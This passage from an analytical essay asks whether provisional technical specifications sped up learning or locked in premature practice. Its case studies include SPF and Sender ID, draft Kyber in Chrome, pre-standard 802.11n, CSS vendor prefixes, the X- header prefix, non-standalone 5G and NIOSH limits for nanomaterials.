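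Conversion is harder to measure because no field links a document to its successor. ISO withdraws a TS whether it was converted or failed, so both outcomes have the same status. A researcher could look for an International Standard with the same number, which would work for ISO/TS 22002-1 and ISO 22002-1 but would miss documents that changed number or merged with others. Each entry links to ISO's page, so someone could check the doubtful cases by hand.

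A careless analyst would misread the records of both Technical Specifications above. ISO/TS 16949 would appear as withdrawn with no ISO successor, which looks like failure, although its replacement has more influence over car suppliers than most International Standards have over any group. ISO/TS 22002-1 would appear as unconverted because the data end two years too early to show its conversion. PAS 220 would not appear because it belonged to BSI. StanDat also has some data on certificates, but its codebook does not list ISO/TS 16949, and the figures end in 2020.

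The conversion rate also depends on when it is measured. Suppose ISO publishes 100 Technical Specifications in one year. Six years later, committees have converted 20 and withdrawn 20 without a successor, while 60 are still in force. The conversion rate is 20% of all the documents but 50% of those whose fate is settled. If committees later convert half of the remaining 60, the rate for all the documents rises to 50%. A sound estimate would group documents by year of publication and report how many had reached each outcome after, for example, three, six and twelve years. This will take longer under the 2026 rules, which let committees wait much longer before deciding what to do with a document.

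The codebook does not give the share of Technical Specifications that become full standards, and the ISO and IEC maintenance rules do not require committees to report it. These are the places one would most expect to find that figure. Any claim that Technical Specifications usually do or do not become full standards should therefore be supported by a count.

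## When has a provisional specification sped up learning?

A provisional specification has led to learning if people used it, found something out and changed the text as a result. The share of provisional specifications that become full standards would not measure this, even if someone had calculated it, because a committee can convert a text that nobody has tried. The clearest example of learning comes from email, where an IETF trial planned to last two years took six.

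### Two ways to check who sent an email

Email's basic protocols let any computer send a message under anyone's domain name, which helps spammers. By the mid-2000s engineers had two similar remedies. With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a domain's owner uses the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names, to publish a list of the servers allowed to send the domain's mail. A receiving server checks whether the sending computer is on the list. Sender ID worked in the same way, but it selected an address from the message's header instead of using the return address that mail servers exchange before the message itself, as SPF did.

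The IETF could not agree on either SPF or Sender ID, so in April 2006 it published both as Experimental documents and asked people to observe them for two years. The trials interfered with each other because Sender ID could read records that domain owners had written for SPF. *Sender Policy Framework (SPF)* (Wong and Schlitt, 2006) warns that people relying on Sender ID "may lose valid messages" as a result.

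The two years passed without a decision. In January 2009 a participant on the IETF's mailing list, sm (2009), suggested retiring both protocols because the period had ended and mail might be going missing. A formal proposal to do so, *Reclassification of Sender ID and SPF to Historic Status*, expired. The IETF did not set up a working group to complete the work until 2012, and it wrote the group's charter, *SPF Update* (2012), on the assumption that SPF had succeeded and that Sender ID deserved no further work. The measurements that followed therefore did more to document SPF's success than to decide between the two protocols.

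*Resolution of the Sender Policy Framework (SPF) and Sender ID Experiments* (Kucherawy, 2012), published by the IETF as RFC 6686, reported three surveys of domain records, covering which protocol the records were written for and which type of DNS record held them. SPF's developers had used the general-purpose text type from the start. DNS experts later insisted on a dedicated type, and the 2006 specification allowed both.

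| Survey | Domains queried | Used the text type | Used the dedicated type | Written for SPF | Written for Sender ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, most-visited domains | 1,000,000 | 39.8% | 0.7% | 39.6% | 0.5% |
| Trusted Domain Project, domains seen in email | 278,353 | 56.4% | 1.0% | 53.9% | 2.6% |
| Hotmail, live email | 100,000 | 46.2% | 1.0% | Not available | Not available |

(Hotmail's figures are slightly odd. It counted 954 domains with the dedicated type but 1,383 with both types, so it must have counted differently from the other two.)

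The gap between the protocols is large, but the last column understates Sender ID's use, because a receiver could apply Sender ID to a record written for SPF. Nobody can see from outside which check a receiving server runs, so Kucherawy also looked at software and found six code libraries and 22 mail servers with SPF built in, compared with 13 commercial Sender ID products on a list last updated in 2007. A scan of 371,779 mail servers found that 4.7% advertised an extension that helps Sender ID, and 97% of those ran one company's system.

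The surveys contain much less evidence about which protocol worked better. SPF and Sender ID gave the same result more than 95% of the time in a sample of about 150,000 messages. Hotmail found about 80% agreement across billions of messages. Neither comparison included a check of whether the messages that failed were actually forged. Kucherawy found no sign that either protocol was more accurate, and relied on people's existing deployment choices for the technical comparison. The work on QWERTY gives some reason to be wary of that, since a design can also become popular because it had a head start.

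The trial revealed more about the details of SPF. The 2006 text recommended that a domain publish its list in both record types but required only one. If one company published only the dedicated type and another checked only the text type, both would comply, but the second would never find the first's list. Kucherawy reported that almost no software asked for the dedicated type. In the second survey, 4,360 domains answered a query for the text type, but queries to them for the dedicated type timed out.

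These numbers mattered because the working group's charter allowed it to remove unused features but not those in current use. When someone objected in August 2013 that dropping the dedicated type broke this rule, a member who signed as John (2013) replied that the group had discussed it at "painful, extensive length" and that removal was the least bad fix. About 1% of domains published such records, so calling the type unused was a judgement, though a fairly easy one given the surveys.

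*Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email* (Kitterman, 2014), published as RFC 7208, moved SPF onto the standards track and restricted it to DNS text records. It also limited how many fruitless DNS lookups one check can cause and added advice from eight years of operation. According to Kitterman, every change to the requirements either corrected an error or recorded operational experience. The working group strongly discouraged a matching method called "ptr" but kept it because people were using it.

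SPF meets the test for learning because it has a named clause, a measurement and a revised text. The Experimental label was only partly responsible. People were running SPF before the IETF published it, and they would have discovered some of the faults anyway. But the label let the IETF publish two rival protocols when it couldn't choose one, and the steering group's request for a review gave somebody a reason to collect the data.

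### Draft encryption that browsers could remove

A browser opening a secure connection must first agree on a secret key with the server. A powerful enough quantum computer would break the usual method, X25519, and an attacker can record traffic today to decrypt once such a computer exists. NIST had chosen the Kyber algorithm as the basis for a safer standard, but was still writing the standard when Google prepared to launch a draft version in Chrome in 2023.

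Chrome combined Kyber with X25519 so that a connection would stay secure if either of them held. This is an unusually good way to try an immature specification, because a flaw in Kyber would have left users about as safe as before. Chrome 124, released in April 2024, turned the draft on by default on desktop, as Google's *Advancing Our Amazing Bet on Asymmetric Cryptography* describes.

Each key-exchange method in the TLS encryption protocol has its own number. The separate number for draft Kyber made it removable in the following way:

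1. The browser's opening message lists the methods it supports. Chrome listed the Kyber combination under the number 0x6399, which the public registry labels as a draft.
2. The server picks a number it recognises. A server that had never heard of 0x6399 ignored it and used X25519 alone.
3. NIST published the final algorithm, ML-KEM, in August 2024. The changes from Kyber were small, but they made the two incompatible, according to a Google statement in Slashdot's *Chrome Switching To NIST-Approved ML-KEM Quantum Encryption*.
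4. Engineers gave the ML-KEM combination a new number, 0x11EC. Servers could support both numbers for a while, and browsers could change over when they were ready.

If ML-KEM had reused the old number, an outdated browser and an updated server would have agreed on a method, calculated different keys and failed to connect. Because ML-KEM had a new number, they found no match and fell back to X25519. The user lost protection against quantum computers until the next update but could still load the page.

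The changeover was quick. BoringSSL's *Implement X25519MLKEM768 for TLS*, a change to the encryption library that Chrome uses, told developers to move from Kyber to ML-KEM. On 6 September 2024, Westerbaan (2024) announced in *Planned changes to Cloudflare's post-quantum deployment* that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, would support both for a time. A week later, Google (2024) announced that Chrome 131 would drop Kyber. Chrome 131 came out in November, about seven months after Chrome 124.

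Google dropped Kyber partly to avoid lock-in, saying that Kyber had always been experimental and that continuing to support it "risks ossification on non-standard algorithms". Key size was also a reason. The browser has to guess which method a server will accept and send the key material in advance, which takes 1,216 bytes for the ML-KEM combination and 32 for X25519 alone. Chrome could not reasonably send both a Kyber key and an ML-KEM key in every opening message, so it left servers to support both methods.

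Cloudflare counted just under 2% of its TLS 1.3 connections as protected against quantum computers in March 2024, and about 13% by the end of the year. These totals combine Kyber and ML-KEM, so they measure how fast the protection spread but not how fast use of the draft declined. In August 2026, Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues (2026) formally declared the draft numbers obsolete in *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*, and the registry now marks them as discouraged.

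This case is a weaker example of learning than it appears, because the faults the rollout revealed were in other companies' network equipment, some of which could not cope with a longer opening message. The manufacturers had to fix their products, but the faults led to no change in the algorithm. NIST's changes to Kyber came from its own review. Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute the one visible change to the combination, which now puts the ML-KEM part first, to NIST's rule that the first of two combined secrets must come from an approved method. The closest thing to a lesson that reached a text was in a different document, an IETF draft on helping browsers guess correctly. One engineer who replied to Westerbaan remarked that changing between such large keys was "not the smoothest", and hoped that the draft would be ready for the next change.

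The trial was much better evidence that people can withdraw a provisional specification after wide use. But browsers update themselves, a few companies control much of the traffic, and no regulation required anyone to use the draft, whereas some regulations did require trial-use specifications for health data exchange. A committee whose users have to renegotiate contracts or retrain staff could also use a separate number and still find removal slow.

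### Wi-Fi products that arrived before the standard

In 2002, IEEE, whose 802.11 standards are the basis of Wi-Fi, began work on a faster version called 802.11n. Its members voted down the first full draft in April 2006. Some companies built products to that draft anyway, and O'Reilly's *Introduction to 802.11n-2009* calls the products' compatibility with one another "spotty".

The Wi-Fi Alliance, the trade association that certifies Wi-Fi products, announced that it would start certifying products to a draft of the standard in the first half of 2007, with a second phase once the standard was final (Wi-Fi Alliance, 2006). The IEEE had just pushed its target for the final standard back to 2008, and analysts expected companies to ship tens of millions of pre-standard devices in 2007. The Alliance could either test draft products or let them be sold untested. It promised that the certification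 mark would identify the products to buyers as pre-standard.

Draft 2.0 of 802.11n passed in March 2007 by 232 votes to 46, and certification started in June. A year later the Wi-Fi Alliance (2008) had certified 325 products and expected nearly half of all Wi-Fi chipsets sold that year to follow the draft. By July 2009, two months before the IEEE approved the final standard, it had certified more than 600 products.

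The Wi-Fi Alliance (2009) stated that all products certified to the draft would work with products certified to the final version, and let them carry the final logo without retesting. The Alliance's members sold these products, so an independent test would be useful. But the claim is plausible for the core functions. InternetNews' *Wi-Fi Certified 802.11n* compared the two sets of requirements and found only one difference in the core. The final version made certification easier by requiring laptops and similar devices to receive one stream of data instead of two.

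Buyers knew less about features outside the core. The final scheme added tests that draft products had never undergone, covering several optional features such as a third data stream and ways to avoid interfering with neighbouring networks. Higgins, in *Wi-Fi Alliance 802.11n Certification Change Complicates Consumer Choices*, objected that products with different capabilities would all carry the same mark, so buyers would have to search through specifications to tell them apart. The Alliance partly addressed this with extra labels, such as "dual-stream n", which a product could carry only after passing the matching tests.

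The early market may also have limited what the IEEE could change. The ballot record fits that idea but doesn't establish it. *P802.11n Working Group Letter Ballot Report* (Stephens, Li and Kraemer, 2008) describes the changes after draft 2.0 as "relatively modest". Comments fell from 3,163 on draft 2.0 to 48 on draft 7.0, but jumped to 1,112 on draft 5.0. Most of that jump came from one persistent voter who wanted older devices to use some of the new features. He changed his vote after the group accepted a compromise on one of them.

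Companies with certified products had a reason to resist changes that would make those products incompatible. But most of the basic design had settled between drafts 1.0 and 2.0, before certification started, so the small number of later changes could also mean that the design was finished. Showing that the market did harm would require evidence that the group knew of a better rule and rejected it to protect existing products.

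The closest candidate for an example concerns channel width. A 40 MHz channel carries more data than a 20 MHz one, but in the crowded 2.4 GHz band it is more likely to interfere with neighbouring networks and Bluetooth devices. Voters from Texas Instruments wanted to ban 40 MHz channels in that band. The group rejected one of these requests by 42 votes to 11, with eight abstentions, arguing that the problem described would rarely occur. Products based on the draft were already on sale by then, so the group could have checked this prediction against them.

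Certification did not stop the group from working on how wide and narrow channels could share the band. In the final scheme, the Alliance required dual-stream products that used only the 2.4 GHz band to start on narrow channels, and tested newly certified products in that band for interference. This suggests the objectors had a point, but hundreds of older products kept their certification without the interference test.

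Most of the recorded feedback on the IEEE's text consisted of comments on drafts, which do not count as use. The Alliance's test plan is better evidence of learning. According to InternetNews, the Alliance looked at which optional features manufacturers tended to build together and based its new labels and tests on those combinations. Use of the draft therefore changed the certification scheme more clearly than it changed the IEEE's text.

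### Two pandemic documents

CEN published CWA 17553, a workshop agreement on face coverings for the general public, in June 2020, three months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. It set out how to test a fabric covering and defined two levels, one for coverings that stop at least 70% of particles about three micrometres across and one for those that stop at least 90%. It did not cover medical masks or protective equipment, which have their own EU laws.

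ISO published ISO/PAS 45005, on working safely during the pandemic, in December 2020. It grew out of guidance that BSI had issued and updated earlier that year. It covered topics from ventilation and cleaning to home working and mental health.

Both documents have successors. CEN replaced the workshop agreement with a Technical Specification in 2022, and in 2023 ISO published ISO 45006, a full standard on managing infectious diseases at work in general. A committee may rewrite a document because of what its users found, but also because official health advice has changed or the old text was written in a hurry, so a successor alone is not evidence of learning. To count either case as learning, someone would have to name a clause and the experience that changed it, as Kitterman did for SPF.

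There are also reasons to expect weak evidence here. A filtration test measures what a fabric stops in a laboratory, not whether its wearers infect fewer people. With workplace guidance, an employer might adopt a dozen measures in the same week while infections rose or fell across the country, so nobody could attribute the result to one clause. There was also little time to gather evidence, since Austria and Germany were already requiring medical-grade masks in shops and on public transport by early 2021, a year before CEN's revised text on fabric masks appeared.

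I would therefore say that both documents were produced quickly, but that it is unproven whether they sped up learning. Speed alone may have been enough. In the summer of 2020, clothing manufacturers with no experience of masks needed some common test, and face coverings wear out within months, so switching to a better design was easy.

### What helped the trials that worked

The other three cases had several useful features in common, though to very different degrees.

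| Trial | Question | Measurement | How people could identify the trial version | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPF and Sender ID | Which protocol should go forward? | Surveys of domain records and comparisons of results | Version tags, but Sender ID could also read SPF's records | A working group, after six years |
| Draft Kyber | Informal: would connections still work? | Connection failures during the rollout | A separate number in every connection | Google and other operators, within months of the final standard |
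| Draft 802.11n | Do products from different makers work together? | Laboratory certification tests | "Draft 2.0" in the certification mark | The Wi-Fi Alliance, by moving the products into the final scheme |

Three successes can't prove that these features cause learning, especially as people are more likely to document a trial that went well. But it is fairly easy to see how each feature helped, and what went wrong where it was weak.

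What people record depends on the question they are trying to answer. The IETF asked which protocol should go forward without first defining success, so its eventual answer was based mostly on popularity. In 2006 it could have asked how many forged messages each protocol caught and how many genuine ones it blocked. Operators would have had to label a sample of mail by hand, which is tedious but possible, and the IETF would have learned whether either protocol worked well.

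A clear marker can guide software as well as warn users. Software could act on Kyber's number automatically, whereas a "draft" label on a Wi-Fi box only helped buyers who read it and knew what it meant. Where the marker was ambiguous, as with the records that both email protocols could read, one trial could damage the other and make its results less clear.

Ending a trial also requires someone with the authority and a reason to end it. Google could remove Kyber from Chrome in a scheduled update, and wanted to avoid supporting two algorithms. Nobody had a comparable reason to retire Sender ID. It stayed Experimental until February 2020, when the IETF's *Moving RFC 4405, RFC 4406, RFC 4407 (Sender-ID) to Historic* (2020) moved it to Historic status, more than seven years after Kucherawy reported that hardly anyone was using it.

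## When has a provisional specification locked in a premature practice?

Google could drop draft Kyber from Chrome within months because connections still worked without it. Browser makers had earlier tried a similar idea for web design, giving each experimental feature its own name, but browsers still have to support dozens of those names. No law had steered designers towards using them, whereas radio rules had once steered carmakers' choices.

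### Browser prefixes

Web designers control how a page looks with CSS, a language made up of properties such as border-radius, which rounds the corners of a box. A working group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes the CSS specifications. Under its policy, browser makers were supposed to put a prefix on a new property's name until the specification reached Candidate Recommendation, a late stage in the W3C's process. WebKit, the engine in Safari and, at that time, Google's browsers, supported -webkit-border-radius. Firefox supported -moz-border-radius, and Opera and Microsoft had their own prefixes. A browser skips any property it doesn't recognise, so if a page used only one browser's prefix, visitors using other browsers saw square corners but could still use the page.

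The scheme could fail even when designers respected it. Sivonen explained in *Vendor Prefixes Are Hurting the Web* (2011) that a conscientious designer who wanted to leave the plain name free would write only the prefixed versions that existed at the time. If WebKit had the feature first, the page contained only the WebKit name. When Firefox later added the same effect, the designer had moved on to another job and the page didn't use it. Other designers followed expert advice and also added the plain name, guessing what the final version would look like. Their pages were more likely to keep working, but they spread the use of a name that the working group had wanted to keep free until it finished.

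On phones, WebKit had close to a monopoly among browsers that ran on the device itself, so a designer with a deadline could satisfy the client using only WebKit-prefixed names. Of the 30,087 popular sites covered in Mozilla's *CSS vendor-prefix compatibility*, 1,245 used animated transitions between styles, and 336 of those (about 27%) used only the WebKit-prefixed names. That was just 1.1% of all the sites, but people tend to blame the browser when a page looks wrong.

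Mozilla, which makes Firefox, called the result a prisoner's dilemma. If no rival copied WebKit's prefix, designers would still have some reason to use the standard names. Any rival that copied it might display more sites properly, but would also assure designers that the prefix would always work. Microsoft announced support for one WebKit property in May 2010 and withdrew it a day later after complaints. Opera released a test version that supported several in April 2012. Mozilla thought it very unlikely that Firefox would follow, because its experiments had fixed few sites and made some worse. Some sites also depended on other features that only WebKit had.

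Mozilla changed its mind a few years later. In 2015, miketaylr proposed in *Implement some non-standard APIs for web compatibility* that Firefox support the most important WebKit names, using the list in Microsoft's new Edge browser as a guide. Firefox turned many of them on by default in 2016.

The -webkit- prefix is now part of a standard from WHATWG, the group in which Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla maintain HTML. The standard, *Compatibility*, lists 57 properties that every browser must accept under their -webkit- names. For WebKit's colour gradients, it refers browser makers to a W3C draft of February 2011. They therefore have to keep two sets of rules for drawing gradients. For example, an angle of 0 degrees points right in the draft but up in the final version.

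Atkins (2015), who edited several CSS specifications, planned to move the required WebKit names into the main documents because browser makers needed them "in order to realistically support web content". The list may still grow, as Holbert (2025) described another such feature as "de-facto required for web compatibility".

The prefixed names meet the test for lock-in. The standard names were clearly better, since one line worked in every browser. Changing a page takes minutes, but somebody has to find it, edit it and test it, and the owner of an old site that looks fine has no reason to pay for that. If a browser maker dropped support for the prefixed names, its users would see broken pages.

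The harm is fairly small today, though, because most of the 57 names are simple aliases that take little work to keep. In *Vendor Prefixes Are A Rousing Success*, Russell (2011), a Google engineer, replied to Sivonen that prefixes had let designers use rounded corners, gradients and animations well before the specifications were ready, and that the drawbacks were minor by comparison. He also doubted that a committee could design good features without letting people build things with them. Gradients partly support him, because their syntax changed a good deal between the first WebKit version and the standard, so the prefix did leave the group room to revise. But Russell doesn't name a change prompted by a designer's discovery, so the evidence that the group learned from designers is incomplete.

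Other defenders of prefixes blamed the W3C's pace. *In defense of CSS prefixes* (van Kesteren, 2010) endorsed a Mozilla engineer's view that the working group had been too slow to take properties to Candidate Recommendation. If the group had finished sooner, designers would have had less time to use prefixed names across the web.

Russell also predicted that once more than 90% of people had browsers that supported a standard feature, practically nobody would still include the prefixes. He later took a different view. CSS-Tricks' *Alex Russell on the current problem with testing experimental web features* quotes him as saying "that's not what happens" about the hope that designers would drop the ugly names once standards arrived.

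### Experiments that expire

Russell concluded that the web had lacked a way to limit experiments. Google introduced one in Chrome in 2016, called an origin trial:

1. A developer registers a site's address (its "origin") with Google and receives a token.
2. The site sends the token with its pages, and Chrome turns the experimental feature on only for those pages.
3. The token expires and the trial has an end date. The first trial normally lasts at most six Chrome releases, about half a year at one release every four weeks. The feature's developers can ask for up to three more releases if they show progress.
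4. If the feature appears in more than 0.5% of all page loads in Chrome, Google can turn it off early.

A feature can evidently become awkward to remove long before most of the web uses it. In Mozilla's figures, only 1.1% of sites depended on WebKit's names for transitions, yet rivals were already under pressure to copy them. The half-percent figure isn't strictly comparable, because it counts page loads rather than sites.

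A designer who knows that a feature will stop working has to build a page that works without it. In 2011 Russell proposed a gentler rule, under which a browser maker would get as long to remove a prefixed feature as the W3C had taken to standardise it. If Opera introduced a feature in 2012 and the W3C standardised it in 2014, Opera would remove the prefixed version by 2016. But this rule relied on each company being willing to break pages that its users liked. With an origin trial, the site's owner accepts the end date before starting.

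Sivonen had wanted to keep experiments in test versions of browsers, which ordinary visitors don't use. An origin trial reaches them, so it should produce better evidence, but developers may still be put off because the trial is temporary. A CSS-Tricks writer admits to being less inclined to play with new features until they seem permanent, so the feedback probably comes disproportionately from enthusiasts and from companies that can afford to build a page twice.

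### The "X-" label

Internet engineers had been marking experimental names for much longer. In 1975 Brian Harvey suggested starting the names of purely local file transfer options with X. Under the 1982 email specification, no standard extension would ever begin with "X-", so people could invent fields such as X-Priority without clashing with a standard name.

In 2012 the IETF gave up on marking experimental names with an "X-" prefix when it published RFC 6648, *Deprecating the "X-" Prefix and Similar Constructs in Application Protocols*. Saint-Andre, Crocker and Nottingham (2012) explain that the trouble starts when an experiment succeeds and the standard version needs a name without the X-. Older programs recognize only the old name and some newer ones may recognize only the new one, so they can't work together. To avoid that, programmers support the X- name indefinitely, and it becomes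 a standard in practice. By 1989 the IETF was already advising that file transfer programs accept both forms of any command whose name had originally started with an X. Web software likewise had to treat "x-gzip" and "gzip" as the same compression method.

Reviewers may find a security flaw during standardisation and change how the field works. A program that treats the old and new names as equivalent can then bring the flaw back.

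X-Forwarded-For is probably the most familiar X- header still in use. When a request to a website passes through an intermediary, such as a load balancer that spreads traffic over many machines, the website receives the intermediary's address instead of the visitor's. Squid's developers introduced X-Forwarded-For in their widely used proxy program to pass on the visitor's address. Other X- headers carried related details, such as whether the visitor had used an encrypted connection. In June 2014 the IETF published RFC 7239, which defined a standard header called Forwarded. It groups the details from each intermediary, which a program can't always do when it reads them from separate X- headers.

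More than a decade later, the large cloud providers' load balancers still add X-Forwarded-For, and web software commonly looks for it. Switching to Forwarded can create a security hole. Websites use the visitor's address to block abuse and limit login attempts, and an attacker can put a false address in the header. A carefully configured load balancer replaces or discards any X-Forwarded-For value the visitor sent. But if the website starts trusting Forwarded before the load balancer is configured to clean that header too, the attacker can put the false address there. Operators therefore have to change all the equipment in the right order, and the benefit is a tidier header.

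For many operators, replacing the old header is not worth the effort. Liebowitz and Margolis would presumably see no inefficiency in keeping it, and for a site with one load balancer they would be right. X-Forwarded-For still meets the test for lock-in, but the loss is modest. Saint-Andre and colleagues made no recommendation on whether existing X- names should change.

RFC 6648, which deprecated the X- prefix for new names, advises developers to assume that any name they create might become permanent, and to choose one that could stay. An organisation can record a name's status in a public registry, with separate lists for provisional and permanent entries. Moving an entry from one list to the other doesn't break any software, whereas removing the X- from a name does.

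RFC 6648 covers only text names, not numbers, which are sometimes scarce or unavoidable even in an experiment. Draft Kyber's separate number, which kept two incompatible versions apart, is therefore consistent with the RFC. A separate name does more harm when the experimental and final versions are nearly the same, as they were for many CSS properties.

### 5G on a 4G core

A mobile network has radio equipment that communicates with phones and a core that identifies subscribers and connects them to the internet. 3GPP, the partnership of regional standards bodies that writes mobile specifications, approved its first 5G radio specifications in December 2017. They covered "non-standalone" 5G, in which the new radio carries extra data but the network still uses a 4G core and controls the connection through a 4G radio link. The specifications for standalone 5G, which has its own core, followed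 about six months later.

Companies in the industry had publicly asked for the early version in February 2017, and 3GPP agreed the next month, according to the UC San Diego Center for Wireless Communications' *3GPP Completes Initial 5G NR Specification*. The early version had no experimental label, but the industry always expected non-standalone networks to be "a midway point", as RCR Wireless put it. In 3GPP's interview *First NR specs & 5G system progress* (2018), Balazs Bertenyi, the chairman of the radio group, said that early adopters mainly wanted faster mobile broadband. If 3GPP didn't start with features that operators would deploy, he asked, "how would you gain experience with the new technology?"

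Most operators have stayed at the midway point. The table compares *Public Networks & Operators* (2026) from GSA, the equipment suppliers' association; a count by the manufacturer Ericsson, given in IEEE ComSoc's *Ericsson's Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss*; and *The number of 5G SA launches reached record levels in 2025* from the consultancy Analysys Mason.

| Who counted | Date | 5G launches | Standalone launches |
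|---|---|---|---|
| GSA | August 2026 | 360 operators with any commercial 5G | 98, including soft launches |
| Ericsson | November 2026 | 390 operators with any commercial 5G | Almost 100 |
| Analysys Mason | January 2026 | 384 non-standalone networks | 85 |

The totals are a little unreliable, as GSA had counted 392 operators with 5G in April. But on either of the first two counts, only about a quarter of 5G operators have gone standalone, eight years after 3GPP finished the specification. South Korea's SK Telecom was among the companies that welcomed the early version in 2017, and it set its commercial standalone launch for 1 December 2026, according to Telecompaper's *SK Telecom launches commercial 5G standalone services*.

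Part of the difficulty is technical. Suppose an operator has 40 MHz of spectrum for 4G and 60 MHz for 5G. A phone on the non-standalone network can use all 100 MHz by connecting to both at once. On a standalone network it can use only the 60 MHz, so moving to the newer design might make the phone slower. The operator could let 4G and 5G share frequencies, but *6G Architecture and Migration Options* (2026), from the operator alliance NGMN, notes that poor performance and high costs limited the use of sharing.

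3GPP did specify ways to combine a 5G core with both kinds of radio link, in a third batch of specifications due in 2019. *RAN adjusts schedule for 2nd wave of 5G specifications* (Bertenyi, 2018) announced a three-month delay to that batch, because the group had put "extreme focus" on keeping the specifications for the first deployments stable. A short delay can't explain much by itself. The early release worked well as a first step, but the industry never built an easy way to move on from it. Qualcomm (2024) counts five standardised combinations of 4G and 5G equipment, of which operators deployed only two, and neither offers a 5G core together with both radio links.

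The argument that non-standalone 5G caused lock-in is that the better design, standalone 5G, was known from the start. A standalone network allows "slicing", for example, in which an operator reserves part of the network's capacity for a particular customer. To offer slicing, an operator that began with non-standalone 5G has to buy and test a new core, and the change may make ordinary phones slower. Ericsson's *6G without the complexity* says that offering two designs fragmented the market, because manufacturers had to develop features for both. Ericsson sells standalone equipment, so it has an interest in making this claim, but the operators in NGMN make a similar complaint.

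Yet NGMN also acknowledges that some operators may see no clear value in moving to standalone 5G. If customers won't pay much for slicing, waiting is an ordinary commercial decision. Stronger evidence for this view comes from Analysys Mason, which reports that operators launched 54 new non-standalone networks in 2025, the most in any year since 2020. Standalone specifications had been available for seven years, and a new 5G network has no earlier 5G equipment to protect. These operators did want to reuse their 4G cores, but those cores predated anything 3GPP published about 5G.

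The slow move may have another explanation. IEEE ComSoc's *NGMN Addresses Multi-RAT Spectrum Sharing Ahead of 3GPP RAN#114 Meeting* says that 3GPP described the 5G core's architecture in too little detail for manufacturers to build compatible versions. If this caused the slow move, the problem was in the later specification, and holding back the early one wouldn't have helped.

This looks more like a sensible sequence with a badly planned second half than like lock-in. Operators got 5G into use quickly, and GSMA Intelligence's *The State of 5G 2026* (2026) reports that networks covered more than half the world's population by the end of 2025. Showing lock-in would require finding operators that would profit from standalone 5G if they were starting afresh but can't justify the cost of conversion. Such operators may well exist, but they can't be identified from counts of launches.

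The experience is already affecting plans for 6G, which is some evidence of learning. NGMN wants 3GPP to settle early on one main route from 5G, in which the two generations share spectrum. Ericsson agrees, and also wants to rule out designs in which a phone connects to both generations at once. NGMN's members could not agree to rule out those designs, because the members may need a fallback if sharing slows down 5G.

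### Who the label binds

A provisional label mainly signals to a standards body that it may still change the specification. In these cases, the label did little to make users prepare for a change. The CSS working group considered itself free to revise prefixed features, but designers had already delivered sites that used them and been paid. Programmers could see from the "X-" prefix that a field was not standard, but that didn't matter to anyone whose software worked. 3GPP and the operators both planned to move to standalone 5G, but nobody had committed to buying the second core.

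Each of these users could reasonably change nothing, because the resulting problems would fall mostly on others, such as rival browser makers, or would not appear for some years. A clearer warning would probably have changed little, since Sivonen's careful designers already understood the prefix. In an origin trial, by contrast, the experimental feature stops working when the token expires, even if the designer has forgotten that it was an experiment.

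## What happened in fields where the hazards could not yet be measured?

A web page that relies on the wrong prefix looks broken straight away, but a worker who breathes in too much of a harmful dust may feel well for twenty years, so nobody finds out quickly that an exposure limit was wrong. Early safety documents on nanotechnology, robots that work beside people and automated driving all had too little evidence about harm to draw on. Some gave numbers anyway, while others gave only definitions and procedures.

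### A vocabulary for nanoparticles

A nanoparticle usually has at least one dimension of about 1 to 100 nanometres. For comparison, a sheet of paper is roughly 100,000 nanometres thick. At this size a substance can behave differently from the same substance in bulk. That makes nanoparticles useful, but it also means existing safety data may not apply to them.

BSI started by defining terms for the industry in PAS 71, *Vocabulary. Nanoparticles* (2005). ISO's nanotechnology committee followed with the ISO/TS 80004 series of Technical Specifications, publishing the core terms in 2010 and revising them in 2015. BSI revised PAS 71 in 2011. Peter Hatto, the chairman of its nanotechnology committee, had said the revision would take account of the terminology work done since 2005, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *British Standards Institution to review Nanotechnology Standard* (2010). BSI withdrew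 PAS 71 in 2018.

In July 2023, ISO's *Nanotechnologies* (2023) replaced four of the Technical Specifications with one full standard. By then the core terms had been provisional for 13 years, and their second edition had outlasted the six years ISO recommended at the time. The delay probably did little harm, since a company can adopt a new definition more cheaply than a new machine. As with the pandemic documents, though, conversion to a full standard alone isn't evidence of learning.

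An agreed definition of a nanoparticle was not enough to determine whether a particular one was dangerous. In 2009 researchers still did not know whether size was the most important property for toxicity, because composition, shape and surface also seemed to affect it.

### What NIOSH declined to recommend

Employers and doctors wanted to know whether companies should test workers who handle nanoparticles but feel well, in the hope of catching disease early. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) held a workshop on this question in April 2007 and published draft guidance that December. NIOSH studies workplace hazards and recommends limits but does not enforce them. It issued its interim guidance, *Current Intelligence Bulletin 60*, in February 2009.

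NIOSH declined to recommend any specific medical screening for workers exposed to nanoparticles. A doctor who screens healthy people has to know which organ to examine and which test would find damage early enough to help. Researchers had tested only a few kinds of nanoparticle on animals, and had published no health studies of workers exposed to those kinds. Screening can also do harm, since chest X-rays expose people to radiation and false alarms lead to worry and further tests.

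NIOSH told employers to find out which jobs involved nanoparticles, control exposure, and continue any medical checks that already applied, such as those for chemicals that were hazardous in bulk form. Employers could also choose to screen their workers. None of these steps depended on knowing exactly what concentration was dangerous. For example, a factory could control exposure by enclosing a dusty process.

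NIOSH then set limits for one material at a time, as toxicity data came in. The figures in the table come from NIOSH's *Occupational Exposure to Carbon Nanotubes and Nanofibers* and from two summaries on the construction safety website eLCOSH Nano, *NIOSH Current Intelligence Bulletin 63* (2014) and *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (2021).

| Year | Material | Recommended limit (micrograms per cubic metre of air) | Main basis |
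|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 (draft) | Carbon nanotubes and nanofibres | 7 | Lowest level that laboratories could measure reliably |
| 2011 | Ultrafine titanium dioxide | 300 | Rat studies, adjusted for human lungs |
| 2013 | Carbon nanotubes and nanofibres | 1 | Animal studies, and the lowest measurable level by then |
| 2021 | Silver nanomaterials | 0.9 | Studies of animals and cells |

The final limits for ultrafine titanium dioxide and carbon nanotubes differ by a factor of 300. If NIOSH had set a single limit for all engineered nanoparticles in 2009, it would have been far too loose for nanotubes or far too strict for titanium dioxide. Size did matter for titanium dioxide, since the limit for ordinary fine particles is 2,400 micrograms, eight times the ultrafine limit. NIOSH (2011) noted that it had never before issued separate guidelines for different particle sizes of the same chemical.

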